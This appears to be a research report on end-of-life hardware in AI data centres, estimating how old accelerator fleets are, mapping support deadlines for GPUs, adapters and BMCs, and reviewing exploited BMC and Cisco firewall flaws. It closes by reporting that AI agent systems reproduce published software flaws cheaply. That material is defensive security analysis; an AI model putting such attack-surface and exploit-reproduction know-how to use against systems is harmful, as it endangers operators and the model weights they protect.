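The accounting range of four to six years is a reasonable guide to how long a large company expects to need a machine when it buys it, but it is probably shorter than the full service life of many accelerators under 2026 conditions. Evidence of longer use is still thin because most AI hardware is too new to have been in service that long. AWS's quarterly depreciation rose from $2.8 billion in early 2024 to $7.3 billion in early 2026, according to Hudson Labs, which means much of its equipment had been in place for only a year or two.

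For planning, six years seems a sensible central figure for an eight-GPU server, with eight years as a realistic longer case. The choice has a large effect on how long the machine runs without fixes:

| Machine | First known end of fixes | Unsupported time in six years of service | Unsupported time in eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 server with Ice Lake processors, in service from July 2021 | June 2027 | Almost none | 2 years |
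| Last Cisco H100 server, shipped October 2025 | July 2030 | 1¼ years | 3¼ years |
| Last Cisco H200 server, shipped September 2026 | June 2029 | 3¼ years | 5¼ years |

In all three cases, fixes end by about the sixth year, so the two extra years of use add two years without support. For the A100 server, this raises the unsupported share of its working life from almost none to a quarter.

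## Estimates of how much unsupported equipment remains

No frontier AI developer or cloud company seems to publish a count of the unsupported parts in its clusters, and outsiders can't look up how old the accelerators are either. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) had to reconstruct the makeup of Meta's fleet from public data, and chose Meta partly because it has disclosed more about its chip counts than its rivals have. Outsiders therefore have to estimate how much unsupported equipment remains, and the best starting point is the age of the fleet.

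### A model of fleet age

A fleet's age depends mostly on how fast its owner's purchases have grown and how long the owner keeps each machine. Suppose purchases grow by a fraction *g* every year and the owner retires each machine after *L* years. If *r* stands for 1/(1 + *g*), each year's purchases are *r* times those of the following year. At 50% growth, *r* is two-thirds. An owner that bought 100 machines in the latest year and keeps each one for six years then has this fleet:

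| Age | Machines |
|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 100 |
| 1 to 2 years | 67 |
| 2 to 3 years | 44 |
| 3 to 4 years | 30 |
| 4 to 5 years | 20 |
| 5 to 6 years | 13 |

Of the 274 machines, 33 are at least four years old, which is 12%.

The same sum works for any growth rate. The whole fleet is proportional to 1 + r + r² + … + r^(L−1), which equals (1 − r^L)/(1 − r). The machines aged *a* years or more are the terms from r^a onwards, which add up to (r^a − r^L)/(1 − r). Dividing the second by the first gives:

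share aged *a* years or more = (r^a − r^L) / (1 − r^L)

If the same number of machines is installed each year and each is kept for *L* years, the share at least *a* years old is (*L* − *a*)/*L*. If machines are kept for six years, a third are at least four years old.

Fast growth therefore lowers the share of old machines in a fleet, but the effect wears off when growth stops. Suppose the owner keeps each machine for six years throughout, and purchases grow by 50% a year for a long time and then stay level. Four years after they level off, the fleet consists of five equal batches and one smaller, older one. The share of machines that are at least four years old has more than doubled, to 29%.

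To turn age into lack of support, *a* has to be the number of years after purchase in which a part still gets fixes. The vendors' documents imply anything from under three years to more than six, depending on the part and on how late in its sales life the owner bought it. For machines kept six years, the unsupported share is:

| Fixes end after | Purchases growing 50% a year | Four years after growth stops | Purchases always level |
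|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 23% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 years | 12% | 29% | 33% |
| 5 years | 5% | 12% | 17% |

While purchases are growing, shortening the support period by a year roughly doubles the unsupported share. Parts in a real fleet have different support periods, so no single row describes the whole fleet.

### Chip sales since 2022

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, has estimated NVIDIA's sales of its main AI chips by quarter. The yearly totals, in millions of chips, are:

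| Year of sale | A100 and A800 | Hopper | Blackwell | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (from February) | 0.73 | 0.04 | – | 0.77 |
| 2023 | 0.29 | 1.01 | – | 1.29 |
| 2024 | – | 3.63 | 0.20 | 3.84 |
| 2025 (to late October) | – | 1.24 | 2.34 | 3.58 |

The A800 is a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. Hopper is the generation that includes the H100 and its Chinese versions, and Blackwell is the next generation.

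NVIDIA's chip sales rose by about 68% in 2023 and almost tripled in 2024, rather than growing at a steady 50%. In 2025 they were running at about 4.4 million chips a year, only 14% more than in 2024. The total computing power sold kept rising much faster, because each Blackwell chip is equivalent to about two and a half H100s by Epoch's estimate.

The A100 and A800 make up 11% of the chips in the table but only about 3% of the computing power, so the choice of measure affects estimates of how much old equipment remains. Epoch measures computing power, which suits its aim of estimating how much AI the world can train and run. For security, the number of machines is the better measure, because a slow server with old firmware can be just as useful to an attacker as a fast one.

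The table leaves out the A100s that NVIDIA sold in 2020 and 2021. An older Epoch AI series suggests that NVIDIA had sold about a quarter of the Ampere generation's eventual computing power by the end of 2021, which would mean that roughly 0.3 million A100s are missing. With those included, only about 3% of these chips were four or more years old in October 2025, compared with the 12% that the model predicts for 50% growth. The fleet was younger because so much of it dated from 2024 and 2025.

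The fleet will get older. The next table shows two scenarios, one in which NVIDIA's sales stay level after 2025 and one in which they grow by 50% a year. Both assume that NVIDIA sold 4.4 million chips in 2025 and that owners retire each chip after six years.

| End of year | Chips at least four years old | Share if sales stay level | Share if sales grow 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.1 million | 7% | 6% |
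| 2027 | 2.1 million | 11% | 8% |
| 2028 | 5.1 million | 23% | 13% |
| 2029 | 8.2 million | 32% | 13% |

The number of old chips is the same in both cases, because NVIDIA has already sold nearly all of them. Faster growth lowers their share only by adding new chips. An operator that reports a falling percentage of unsupported machines could therefore have more of them than before.

The big increase comes in 2028, when the chips from 2024 will be four years old. If these estimates are roughly right, most of the problem of old AI hardware is still to come, and owners have about two years to decide what to do with the large Hopper fleets.

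### How far to trust the sales figures

Epoch AI estimates chip numbers from NVIDIA's reported revenue. According to its *Methodology*, it divides that revenue among chip types using NVIDIA's comments to investors, then divides each type's share by an estimated price. For the A100, it assumes a price of $10,000 to $15,000. The same revenue would mean a third fewer chips at the top of that range than at the bottom.

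NVIDIA's chief executive said the company had shipped four million Hopper and three million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, while Epoch's method gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The figures are close enough to use Epoch's method for a rough projection, but adding half a million Blackwell chips to its estimate would raise sales growth in 2025 from 14% to about 28%.

Epoch cites no such disclosure for the A100, so its estimates are least certain for the oldest part of the fleet. In its older series, Ampere chips accounted for 21% of the computing power of NVIDIA's AI chips at the end of 2024, and Volta chips, the V100's generation, for another 2%. Its newer sales estimates imply only about 9% for the A100 and A800 at that date, even with the missing early sales added. Part of the gap may arise because the newer estimates include only NVIDIA's flagship chips, while the older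 series seems to cover the whole Ampere generation.

If the number of old chips is really two or three times as high, their share at the end of 2026 would be 13% to 19%, not 7%. The later rows of the projection would change much less, because most old chips will be Hoppers by then.

Other makers' totals can be further off. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after Amazon gave its own figure, according to Epoch's *Changelog*. No comparable company figure exists for unsupported parts.

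### Retirements and public tallies

All these figures are for sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not explicitly account for chips that owners have retired, because retirements have little effect on total computing power. But they have a large effect on the number of old machines.

The few available reports suggest that AI hardware stays in use for a long time. Goedecke, a software engineer, reports that the head of AWS said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. NVIDIA first shipped the chip in June 2020, so the oldest of those servers were still under six years old, which is consistent with a service life of six years or longer. Goedecke also mentions Google's public claim that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilisation. Neither claim includes a number of machines, and companies have an interest in making such claims while investors are questioning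 their depreciation.

If owners keep chips for eight years instead of six, the share of chips aged four years or more at the end of 2029 rises from 32% to 37% if sales stay level, and from 13% to 16% if sales grow. The extra machines are the oldest and the most likely to have several unsupported parts.

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) takes a different approach and adds up the NVIDIA GPUs in clusters that somebody has described publicly. On 1 July 2026 it had found:

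| Generation | GPUs in service | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 41,208 | 7% |
| Hopper | 460,904 | 74% |
| Blackwell | About 120,000 | 19% |

The 7% figure for the A100 agrees with the projection for the end of 2026, but I would not give this much weight because Air Street found only about 4% of the A100s that Epoch estimates NVIDIA has sold since 2022.

Operators publicise their new clusters but seldom mention their old ones. Air Street has exact figures for national supercomputers but often only estimates for private fleets. One xAI cluster has 200,000 Hopper GPUs, almost five times the number of GPUs in Air Street's entire A100 list.

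Air Street also tracks which chips researchers name in their papers. It projects 15,327 mentions of the A100 for 2026, about the same as in 2025, and 9,823 of the H100 and H200. Mentions of the V100 are falling by 34% a year. The A100 is therefore still in heavy use six years after its launch, at least in published research. Most of that work probably involves models less valuable than a leading developer's.

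### One A100 cluster, part by part

A chip's age gives only a rough idea of when its cluster loses support, because the parts around it have their own dates. Take a cluster of A100 servers with Intel Ice Lake processors, ConnectX-6 adapters and Quantum switches, all in service since July 2021. The vendors' documents give this timeline:

| Part | End of security fixes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPU driver, if still R535 | June 2026 | Published date |
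| ConnectX-6 models with last orders in October 2021 | October 2026 | Estimate from the five-year rule |
| Ice Lake processors | June 2027 | Published date |
| Other ConnectX-6 models | Some time in 2027 | Three years of long-term firmware, which NVIDIA may extend |
| GPU driver, if R580 | June 2028 | Published date, with a later branch likely |
| Quantum switches | December 2031 or later | Five-year rule, if they are still on sale |
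| Server board and BMC | Unknown | Depends on the server maker |
| Storage system and disks | Unknown | Depends on the supplier |

The cluster first contains an unsupported part when support ends for any of its components. With the R535 driver, that happened in June 2026. With the R580 driver and the discontinued adapters, it happened in October 2026. With the R580 driver and newer adapters, the first known end-of-support date is June 2027 at the latest, at least a year before fixes for the driver end.

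Filling in the unknown dates can move the first lapse earlier but not later. If the server maker stopped fixing the BMC in 2025, the first lapse was in 2025 even if every other row shows a later date, whereas fixes that continue until 2032 would leave the first lapse unchanged. A timeline with gaps therefore gives the latest possible date of the first lapse, and an owner who treats it as the expected date will usually be too optimistic.

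Some lapses are also harder or more expensive to fix than others. Changing the driver branch requires testing and some downtime. Replacing adapters requires new cards, which still cost far less than a new server. The owner cannot swap the Ice Lake processors for a newer generation, because that needs a different board. The owner would have to replace the server, get later fixes through an extended agreement between the server maker and Intel, or accept the risk.

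Two clusters with the same accelerators can have different support timelines if their network adapters differ. NVIDIA lists both ConnectX-6 and ConnectX-7 firmware for the DGX A100, so even machines of that model can have different adapters. Of the two, only ConnectX-7 is in NVIDIA's October 2025 long-term firmware line.

NVIDIA's notes for DGX OS 5 show that it updated the firmware for the A100's ConnectX-6 adapters from version 20.28.4000 in December 2020 to 20.43.2026 in October 2025, but left the firmware for the V100's ConnectX-4 adapters unchanged over the same period. Owners still depend on NVIDIA's support contract for other fixes. DGX OS 5 is built on Ubuntu 20.04, and the contract includes the key that unlocks extended security updates for additional Ubuntu packages.

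An estimate based on chip age is likely to understate the share of servers with at least one unsupported part, because each server contains parts from several vendors. Suppose each server has nine parts with firmware from different companies, and 12% of the parts of each kind are unsupported. If all the lapses are in the same old servers, 12% of servers have an unsupported part. If the lapses are independent, 68% do, because the chance that all nine parts are supported is 0.88 to the ninth power, or 32%. Real fleets fall between these two figures, since old parts tend to be in old servers but vendors end support on different schedules.

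Large operators must track many such timelines. MBI Deep Dives' *Meta's Heterogeneous Fleet* quotes Meta's engineers on the difficulty of deploying five or six types of hardware every year. At that rate, a six-year service life would leave Meta with 30 to 36 types in use at once. The engineers were worried about wasted capacity and extra software work, but a security team also has to find support dates for every type.

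### Where the most valuable weights are

Training moves to new chips quickly. Epoch AI measured how long after a chip's release the last frontier model trained on it was published, counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training computation when it appeared. For the five designs it studied from the V100 onwards, the median was 3.9 years and the longest was 4.5. Meta follows this pattern. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) credits Meta's new Prometheus cluster with making the company's latest family of models possible.

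A cluster that is training a leading model is thus unlikely to contain accelerators whose drivers are no longer supported, but it could still contain a switch or server board with a short support period. The last H200 servers that Cisco shipped will stop receiving fixes after less than three years, which is less time than a new chip is usually used for training.

OpenAI's disclosures give some idea of how old a leading developer's fleet is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's power capacity was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, so at most 11% of the 2025 capacity had been in its fleet for two years or more. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on computing in 2026. If its power capacity also triples, the machines it had at the end of 2023 will make up less than 4% of the fleet at the end of 2026.

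At that pace, only about 1% of a fleet would be four years or older under the cohort model. However, OpenAI rents nearly all its machines, and some may have been in use before OpenAI rented them. The calculation also doesn't cover storage or network equipment, which a data centre may keep when it replaces the accelerators.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes OpenAI's rental contracts as mostly long-term, so older chips stay in its fleet for several years alongside newer ones. Epoch leaves out the A100 and assumes that each year's additions have the same mix of chips as NVIDIA's sales, which gives about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwell chips at the end of 2025. These are modelling assumptions rather than an inventory, but they seem reasonable for a company that has grown so fast.

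About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to running models for users. Each group of machines running a model needs a full copy of its weights, so a popular model may be on thousands of servers. Memory limits how old those servers can be. The larger DGX A100 has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, too little for a trillion weights at one byte each, so such a model would have to be split across at least two machines. Smaller models, including some that are also secret, fit easily on one.

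Copies of a developer's models also run on machines the developer doesn't control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models from their own clouds, and Epoch estimates that this accounts for roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing. Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models may be up to a quarter as large as OpenAI's own fleet. Even a complete inventory from the developer might omit those servers, so a customer or regulator would have to ask the cloud company about them.

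None of the chip estimates covers storage or management servers, and storage is harder to assess than chips. A developer may keep an old model's weights, or the intermediate versions saved during training, long after it has stopped using the chips that produced them, so those files could be on disks older than any accelerator in the building. Management servers usually hold no weights, but an intruder who controls one may be able to reach every machine that does.

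Five leading AI developers used an estimated 38% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the total in operation at about 16 million. Older chips are probably concentrated in the other 62%, where growth has been slower. A worldwide share of 7%, or even 19%, therefore probably overstates how many of the accelerators holding the most valuable weights are old.

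### Scans, surveys and inventories

An internet scan can count old equipment across many organisations by sending requests to public addresses and recording which devices respond. This works for devices at the edge of a network, such as routers and firewalls, if their responses include the model or software version. A scan would miss the BMCs and switches in a well-run AI cluster because they are on private networks. Any it did find would come from the worst-run clusters, so their age would not reliably indicate the age of equipment in other clusters.

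Surveys of companies and governments can cover privately owned equipment, but they depend on what the respondents know. A manager who doesn't realise that one ConnectX-4 variant has lost support will report it as supported. The average organisation also buys differently from an AI developer. If it buys the same number of machines each year, the cohort model predicts that 33% of its machines will be at least four years old, compared with about 1% for a developer that triples its capacity every year. A survey could therefore be accurate for average organisations but greatly overestimate the unsupported share of AI developers' accelerators.

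An operator's own inventory avoids most of these problems and can give a very different answer. The financial company that posted its driver versions on NVIDIA's forum would have had no unsupported equipment in an estimate based on the chips alone, but 28 of its 55 GPUs were on the R535 driver branch, which has since lost support.

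## Case reports of flaws in unsupported equipment

The 28 GPUs that the financial company left on an old driver branch may never be attacked. Estimating how much of this equipment exists doesn't show what happens when somebody finds a flaw in it. For that we need documented cases, and the most useful ones concern BMCs and firewalls.

### A web-server flaw in Intel and Lenovo BMCs

Administrators often manage a BMC from a browser, so its firmware includes a small web server. Intel, Lenovo and other companies have used AMI's BMC firmware, MegaRAC, which contains the open-source web server lighttpd.

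The lighttpd developers fixed a memory error in August 2018, according to *Use-after-free vulnerability in lighttpd version 1.4.50 and earlier* (2024), a note from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws. At the time, nobody obtained a CVE number, a public identifier that many companies rely on to learn which flaws affect the software they use. AMI missed the fix and kept the old version of lighttpd in its firmware.

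*How an Old Bug in Lighttpd Gained New Life in AMI BMC* (2024), by the firmware security company Binarly, reports an old flaw in the Lighttpd web server that was still present in the latest BMC firmware for Intel's M70KLP server and in the firmware of three Lenovo models. Intel and Lenovo declined to fix it because the products had reached end of life. Intel's *Lighttpd* (2024) confirms that the M70KLP will get no "functional, security, or other updates".

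Intel launched the M70KLP in early 2021, about three years before it refused the fix in April 2024. It took the last orders in May 2022 and set 5 July 2022 as the final delivery date, about 21 months before the refusal. A server delivered on the last delivery day came with a three-year warranty, so it could have stayed under warranty for more than a year after the refusal. Intel also let owners contact its support staff about the server until August 2024.

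The fix was more than two years old when Intel launched the server. Intel could have included it in any BMC update while the M70KLP was supported but did not, and the end of support made that oversight permanent. An owner who replaced the server promptly when support ended would still have run the flawed firmware for the server's whole working life.

The flaw is fairly minor. An attacker could crash the web server or learn small pieces of the BMC's memory, which might help exploit a second flaw. The lighttpd developers told CERT/CC that the attacker would have to guess the memory's contents exactly, and that they were unlikely to be sensitive. Neither Binarly nor CERT/CC reports an attack that used the flaw. But Intel's public explanation was the product's age, not the flaw's low severity, so owners have no reason to expect a different answer for a worse flaw.

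Intel also listed its status with CERT/CC as "Not Affected" because the only product with the flaw had reached end of life. CERT/CC added a correction that Intel's products were affected and that users should replace them. An inventory tool that copied only the vendor's entry would have marked the server as safe.

CERT/CC also suggested limiting network access to the web server. An AI cluster with a separate out-of-band network already does much of this, though Binarly found some of the Intel machines exposed to the public internet.

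### The first BMC flaw in the US catalogue

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers have used, and US civilian agencies must deal with each one by a deadline. CISA adds a flaw only when it has evidence of exploitation. The flaw must also have a CVE number and a reasonable remedy, as the security company runZero explains. The remedy is usually a patch, but it can be a change of settings or, occasionally, removal of the product. The lighttpd flaw had no CVE number until June 2024, so CISA could not have listed it before then, even if attackers had been using it for years.

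CISA (2025) added a BMC flaw to the catalogue on 25 June 2025, the first BMC flaw listed there according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Eclypsium, another firmware security company, had disclosed it in March. Like the lighttpd flaw, it is in AMI's MegaRAC, but it is far more serious because a remote attacker can skip the login and take full control of the BMC. The attacker could then alter the BIOS, install malware beneath the operating system or try to reach other machines on the management network. AMI rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*.

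Agencies had three weeks to follow the vendor's instructions or, if no remedy existed, stop using the product, according to the catalogue entry reproduced in NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, a page from the US standards agency's database of flaws. If a server's maker no longer supports it, the owner may have to stop using it. For example, if the M70KLP also has this flaw, Intel's statement rules out a fix.

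Neither CISA nor Eclypsium says who exploited the flaw, how many servers they attacked or what they took. The listing is good evidence that attackers have used a BMC flaw at least once, but it doesn't show how common such attacks are.

The lack of earlier BMC entries is equally hard to interpret. Eclypsium had disclosed other MegaRAC flaws in 2022 and 2023, and none had entered the catalogue. Attackers may have ignored them, or owners may not have noticed the attacks. BMC firmware runs outside the operating system, where antivirus software and similar tools can't inspect it. Eclypsium sells products that look for such flaws, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the NSA had already given a similar warning about BMCs.

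In a 2019 experiment relevant to developers that rent whole servers, Eclypsium showed that a customer could plant malicious BMC firmware on a rented cloud server, and that the firmware could remain there when the next customer took over. To prevent this, the cloud company would have to check or reinstall the firmware between customers. Replacing old hardware would not prevent it.

### The attacks on ageing Cisco firewalls

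Cisco's ASA 5500-X firewalls control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, and can also provide a VPN that lets staff connect securely from outside. In May 2025, government agencies asked Cisco to help investigate attacks on these devices. Cisco (2025) reports that the attackers used several flaws previously unknown to the company, switched off logging and crashed firewalls to prevent analysis.

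On some firewalls, the attackers also altered the code that starts the device, so their access survived restarts and software upgrades. Cisco saw this only on models without Secure Boot, which checks start-up code before the device runs it.

| ASA models | Last date of support | Secure Boot | Compromised in this campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5512-X, 5515-X | August 2022 | No | Yes |
| 5585-X | May 2023 | No | Yes |
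| 5525-X, 5545-X, 5555-X | September 2025 | No | Yes |
| 5506-X, 5508-X, 5516-X | August 2026 | Yes | None observed |

Cisco has high confidence that the attackers were the group behind ArcaneDoor, a campaign it reported in early 2024. It doesn't name a country.

The attackers used flaws that nobody had reported to Cisco and that current products also had. They did not get in because Cisco had stopped issuing fixes, although the case is often used as an argument for replacing unsupported equipment. The old firewalls' main weakness was that they lacked Secure Boot, which no software update could add, just as none can add SEV-SNP to the processors in a DGX A100. An owner who looked only at support dates would have missed this weakness, because some of the compromised models still had valid support contracts in May 2025.

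CISA's *ED 25-03*, an emergency directive of 25 September 2025, gave US civilian agencies until the end of the next day to examine their internet-facing ASA firewalls for signs of compromise. If a firewall passed the check but its support ended on or before 30 September, the agency had to disconnect it permanently by that date. Models supported until August 2026 could stay connected if the agency updated them within a day and installed every later update within 48 hours.

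An agency that couldn't disconnect a firewall in time had to install Cisco's latest update, explain to CISA why it needed the device, and plan for its removal. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also urged organisations to move off end-of-life equipment promptly, according to Computer Weekly's *UK, US urge Cisco users to ditch end-of-life security appliances*.

### Cisco's late fix

Cisco had issued an update for firewalls that it no longer had to fix. The dates for the ASA 5545-X, one of the compromised models, come from a hardware notice (Cisco (2020)), a notice for version 9.12 of its software (Cisco (2022)), and later alerts:

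| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | Last orders |
| December 2020 | Last shipments |
| September 2021 | End of software fixes in the hardware notice |
| February 2024 | End of fixes for version 9.12 in the software notice |
| 25 September 2025 | Cisco discloses the flaws and offers fixes for versions 9.12 and 9.14 |
| 30 September 2025 | Last date of support |

Under the hardware notice, the last 5545-X that Cisco shipped was due only nine months of software fixes. Cisco released a fix for it almost five years after shipping, 19 months after the later of the two published end dates. The update also helped owners of the 5512-X and 5515-X, which had been out of support for three years. When either model starts with the new software, it checks its start-up code and removes the attackers' changes. The 5585-X, which the attackers had also compromised, is not on Cisco's list of models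 that do this.

Owners found the support dates confusing even before the attacks became public. In *ASA 5545-X Software lifecycle*, a September 2025 thread on Cisco's forum, alessandro.s could not find an end-of-life notice for the firewall, although no new software had appeared since April 2024. Another user pointed to the 2020 notice, whose title refers to the "ASA5545" and to subscriptions. The April 2024 update had come more than two years after the scheduled end of fixes in that notice.

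The emergency fix was also easy to miss. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerabilities impacting Cisco ASA and FTD devices* (2025) lists the fixed versions for 9.12 and 9.14, but Cisco's own table of fixed releases, as updated in November 2025, starts at version 9.16. An owner who checked only Cisco's table could conclude that the old firewalls had no fix.

Other vendors have made similar exceptions. Microsoft, for instance, patched the long-retired Windows XP against a flaw that could have let malware spread between computers by itself, according to Patch Day Alert. Both companies still had many customers using the old product, and those customers faced an urgent threat. Intel and Lenovo refused to make an exception for a minor flaw with no reported attacks. NVIDIA made no exception for the ConnectX-4 card whose support had only just ended.

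These few cases suggest that an owner of obscure equipment shouldn't count on an exception, though a large customer with thousands of identical adapters might be able to negotiate one. An exception may also come too late to protect model weights. Cisco released its fix about four months after it joined the investigation, and an intruder could have copied the weights in that time.

### The same attackers on newer firewalls

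In 2025 Cisco had no evidence that the attackers had compromised its newer Firepower and Secure Firewall products, all of which have Secure Boot. But on 23 April 2026, CISA (2026) and its British counterpart published a report on FIRESTARTER, malware that gives attackers lasting access to those devices. The malware stays on a firewall even after the owner installs the September 2025 fixes. Cisco listed seven affected product series. This time the ASA 5500-X was not affected.

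One reply to alessandro.s had suggested replacing the old firewalls with models from the 1200 or 3100 series, both of which are on the 2026 list. The advice was still reasonable, because Cisco says the attackers first got in through the September 2025 flaws, before the owners had installed the fixes. A new firewall that ran the fixed software from its first day would have been safe from this route, but one installed a year earlier and patched late would have been exposed.

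Prompt patching therefore mattered on both old and new models, and it often failed unnoticed. OpenText's *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* (2025) reproduces a November 2025 alert in which CISA said it knew of several organisations that believed they had updated their firewalls but had not reached the minimum safe version.

The one advantage of owning a newer firewall was that Cisco was still obliged to help. Cisco published new software for every affected series and advised owners of compromised firewalls to wipe the device and reinstall its software. An ordinary restart does not remove the malware, but unplugging the device does.

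The 2026 response also extended to cloud companies. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, gave providers six days to complete the required actions and report back. Some of those providers presumably run AI clusters, but the notice doesn't include their findings.

### How many exploited flaws are in unsupported products

CISA's catalogue had 1,726 entries on 26 September 2026, according to GCVE. There seems to be no official count of how many concern unsupported products. Any count would depend on whether it included flaws like those in the Cisco case, which affected both retired and current models.

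The closest figure covers a different set of flaws, those in equipment on the boundary of a network, such as routers and firewalls. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, reports in *Exploring Network Edge Devices* (2026) that 42.5% of the flaws attackers used against this equipment in 2025 affected devices that were "end of life or likely end of life". For flaws used by botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices, the share was 65%.

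The 42.5% share of VulnCheck's exploited edge-device flaws that are in unsupported devices can't be applied to CISA's catalogue, because only 23.7% of VulnCheck's flaws appear there. If VulnCheck's list had 1,000 flaws, 425 would be in unsupported devices and 237 would be in the catalogue. Anywhere from none to all of those 237 could be in unsupported devices.

The 42.5% figure also doesn't measure how much riskier an unsupported device is. If 40% of the edge products in use are unsupported, we would expect about that figure even if attackers ignored support status. If only 10% are unsupported, their share of exploited flaws is more than four times their share of products in use. VulnCheck also counts flaws rather than victims, so a flaw used against one company counts as much as one used against a million home routers.

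The mix of products in VulnCheck's data also makes the findings harder to apply to AI clusters. Consumer routers and other widely sold network products account for 56% of its exploited edge-device flaws. People often keep a home router for many years without updating it, and botnets can attack such devices in bulk. An attacker seeking model weights would instead have to choose a particular target and get past its outer defences before reaching a switch or BMC.

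The commercial site eol.network gets higher numbers with a cruder method. It lists devices that are past their support date and run a software platform that appears in CISA's catalogue. A flaw may affect only certain versions of a platform, as the site acknowledges, so an old switch can be listed because of a flaw introduced in a version it has never run. The list is a reasonable way to choose which devices to check first, but it overstates how many have a flaw that attackers are using.

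### The missing AI clusters

None of these reports describes an attack on an AI cluster, or an attack through a network adapter or InfiniBand switch. Eclypsium argues that AI data centres are attractive targets because they depend heavily on BMCs and are expensive to interrupt, but it gives no example of an attack on one.

We should expect few public examples even if such attacks happen. Government agencies can order firewall owners to look for signs of compromise, but internet scans miss a cluster's BMCs and switches, and a developer that discovers a theft may keep it quiet.

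Differences in detection rates could greatly distort the record. Suppose attackers compromise 1,000 firewalls and 1,000 BMCs in a year. If owners detect one in ten of the firewall attacks and one in 200 of the BMC attacks, they will find 100 compromised firewalls and five BMCs. Someone who looked only at the reported cases would think attackers had compromised 20 times as many firewalls as BMCs, when the true numbers were equal. The real detection rates are unknown, so we can't tell from the public record how often attackers use flaws in a cluster's internal equipment.

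For its investigation, Cisco assigned a full-time team, supplied customers with special software to detect the attackers, and analysed firmware taken from infected firewalls. A cluster owner who suspected that their network adapters were compromised would probably need similar help from NVIDIA, which no longer has any obligation to provide it for cards like the MCX455A-ECAT.

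## Experiments and measurements on the speed of exploit development

Binarly reported that Intel's and Lenovo's BMCs still lacked a lighttpd fix that had been public for more than five years. AI models can now work out what a fix changed within hours, and sometimes build a working exploit for the old flaw in that time. Records of real attacks have changed more slowly than experiments with these models might suggest, though some attackers already use AI this way.

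### How soon attackers use a flaw

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in the first half of 2026. The median time from CVE publication to that evidence was 80 days, compared with 120 days for the 884 flaws in the 2025 sample.

| Time from publication to first evidence of attacks | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
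| None, or attacks came first | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

Attackers had already used the flaws in the first row by the time most owners could read about them, and including these flaws lowers the median a lot. Without them, the 2025 median would be just over a year, and the 2026 median would be between 32 and 365 days, probably about six to nine months. These longer figures are a better guide to how attackers respond to a disclosure. The first row's share shows no clear trend. It was 23.6% in 2024, according to *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026), then rose in 2025 and fell back.

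The median could have fallen in 2026 without attackers working any faster. The number of newly published flaws grew by 45% over the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited ones grew by 10%. When more new flaws are available, attackers will tend to use newer ones, which lowers the median even if each exploit takes as long to write as before. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counts roughly 200 flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication, about the same as in his earlier comparisons (196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025).

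Other samples give very different results. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its entry in CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. This measures how long CISA took to list a flaw, and CISA lists far fewer flaws than VulnCheck. VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded attacks using 61 of its 495 flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

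Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures the mean time from the release of a fix to exploitation. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and five days in 2023, according to Breaker Rolfe (2024) in *Google Mandiant*. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates that it was minus seven days in 2025, meaning that exploitation came a week before the fix on average.

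Installing fixes promptly can prevent many attacks even when the mean time from fix to attack is negative. If attackers use five flaws 60 days before the fix and another five 46 days after it, the mean is minus seven days, yet an owner who installs every fix within a month avoids half the attacks. The negative mean is also weak evidence that attacks before a fix have become much more common. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), at Google, counted 90 flaws attacked before a fix in 2025, down from 100 in 2023.

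All these figures are based on the first attack that somebody noticed. Exploit lag is shorter, because an attacker may have a working exploit for months without using it or being noticed. Experiments measure more directly how long an exploit takes to write.

### Tests of AI models

In 2025, AI systems were already cheaply *reproducing* software flaws, which means triggering them on demand. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes CVE-Genie, a group of AI agents that rebuild a vulnerable program and attack it. CVE-Genie reproduced 51% of 841 published flaws at $2.77 each, according to *FORGE* (2026). In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), on flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), successful runs took 12 to 19 minutes on average and cost about $2.50.

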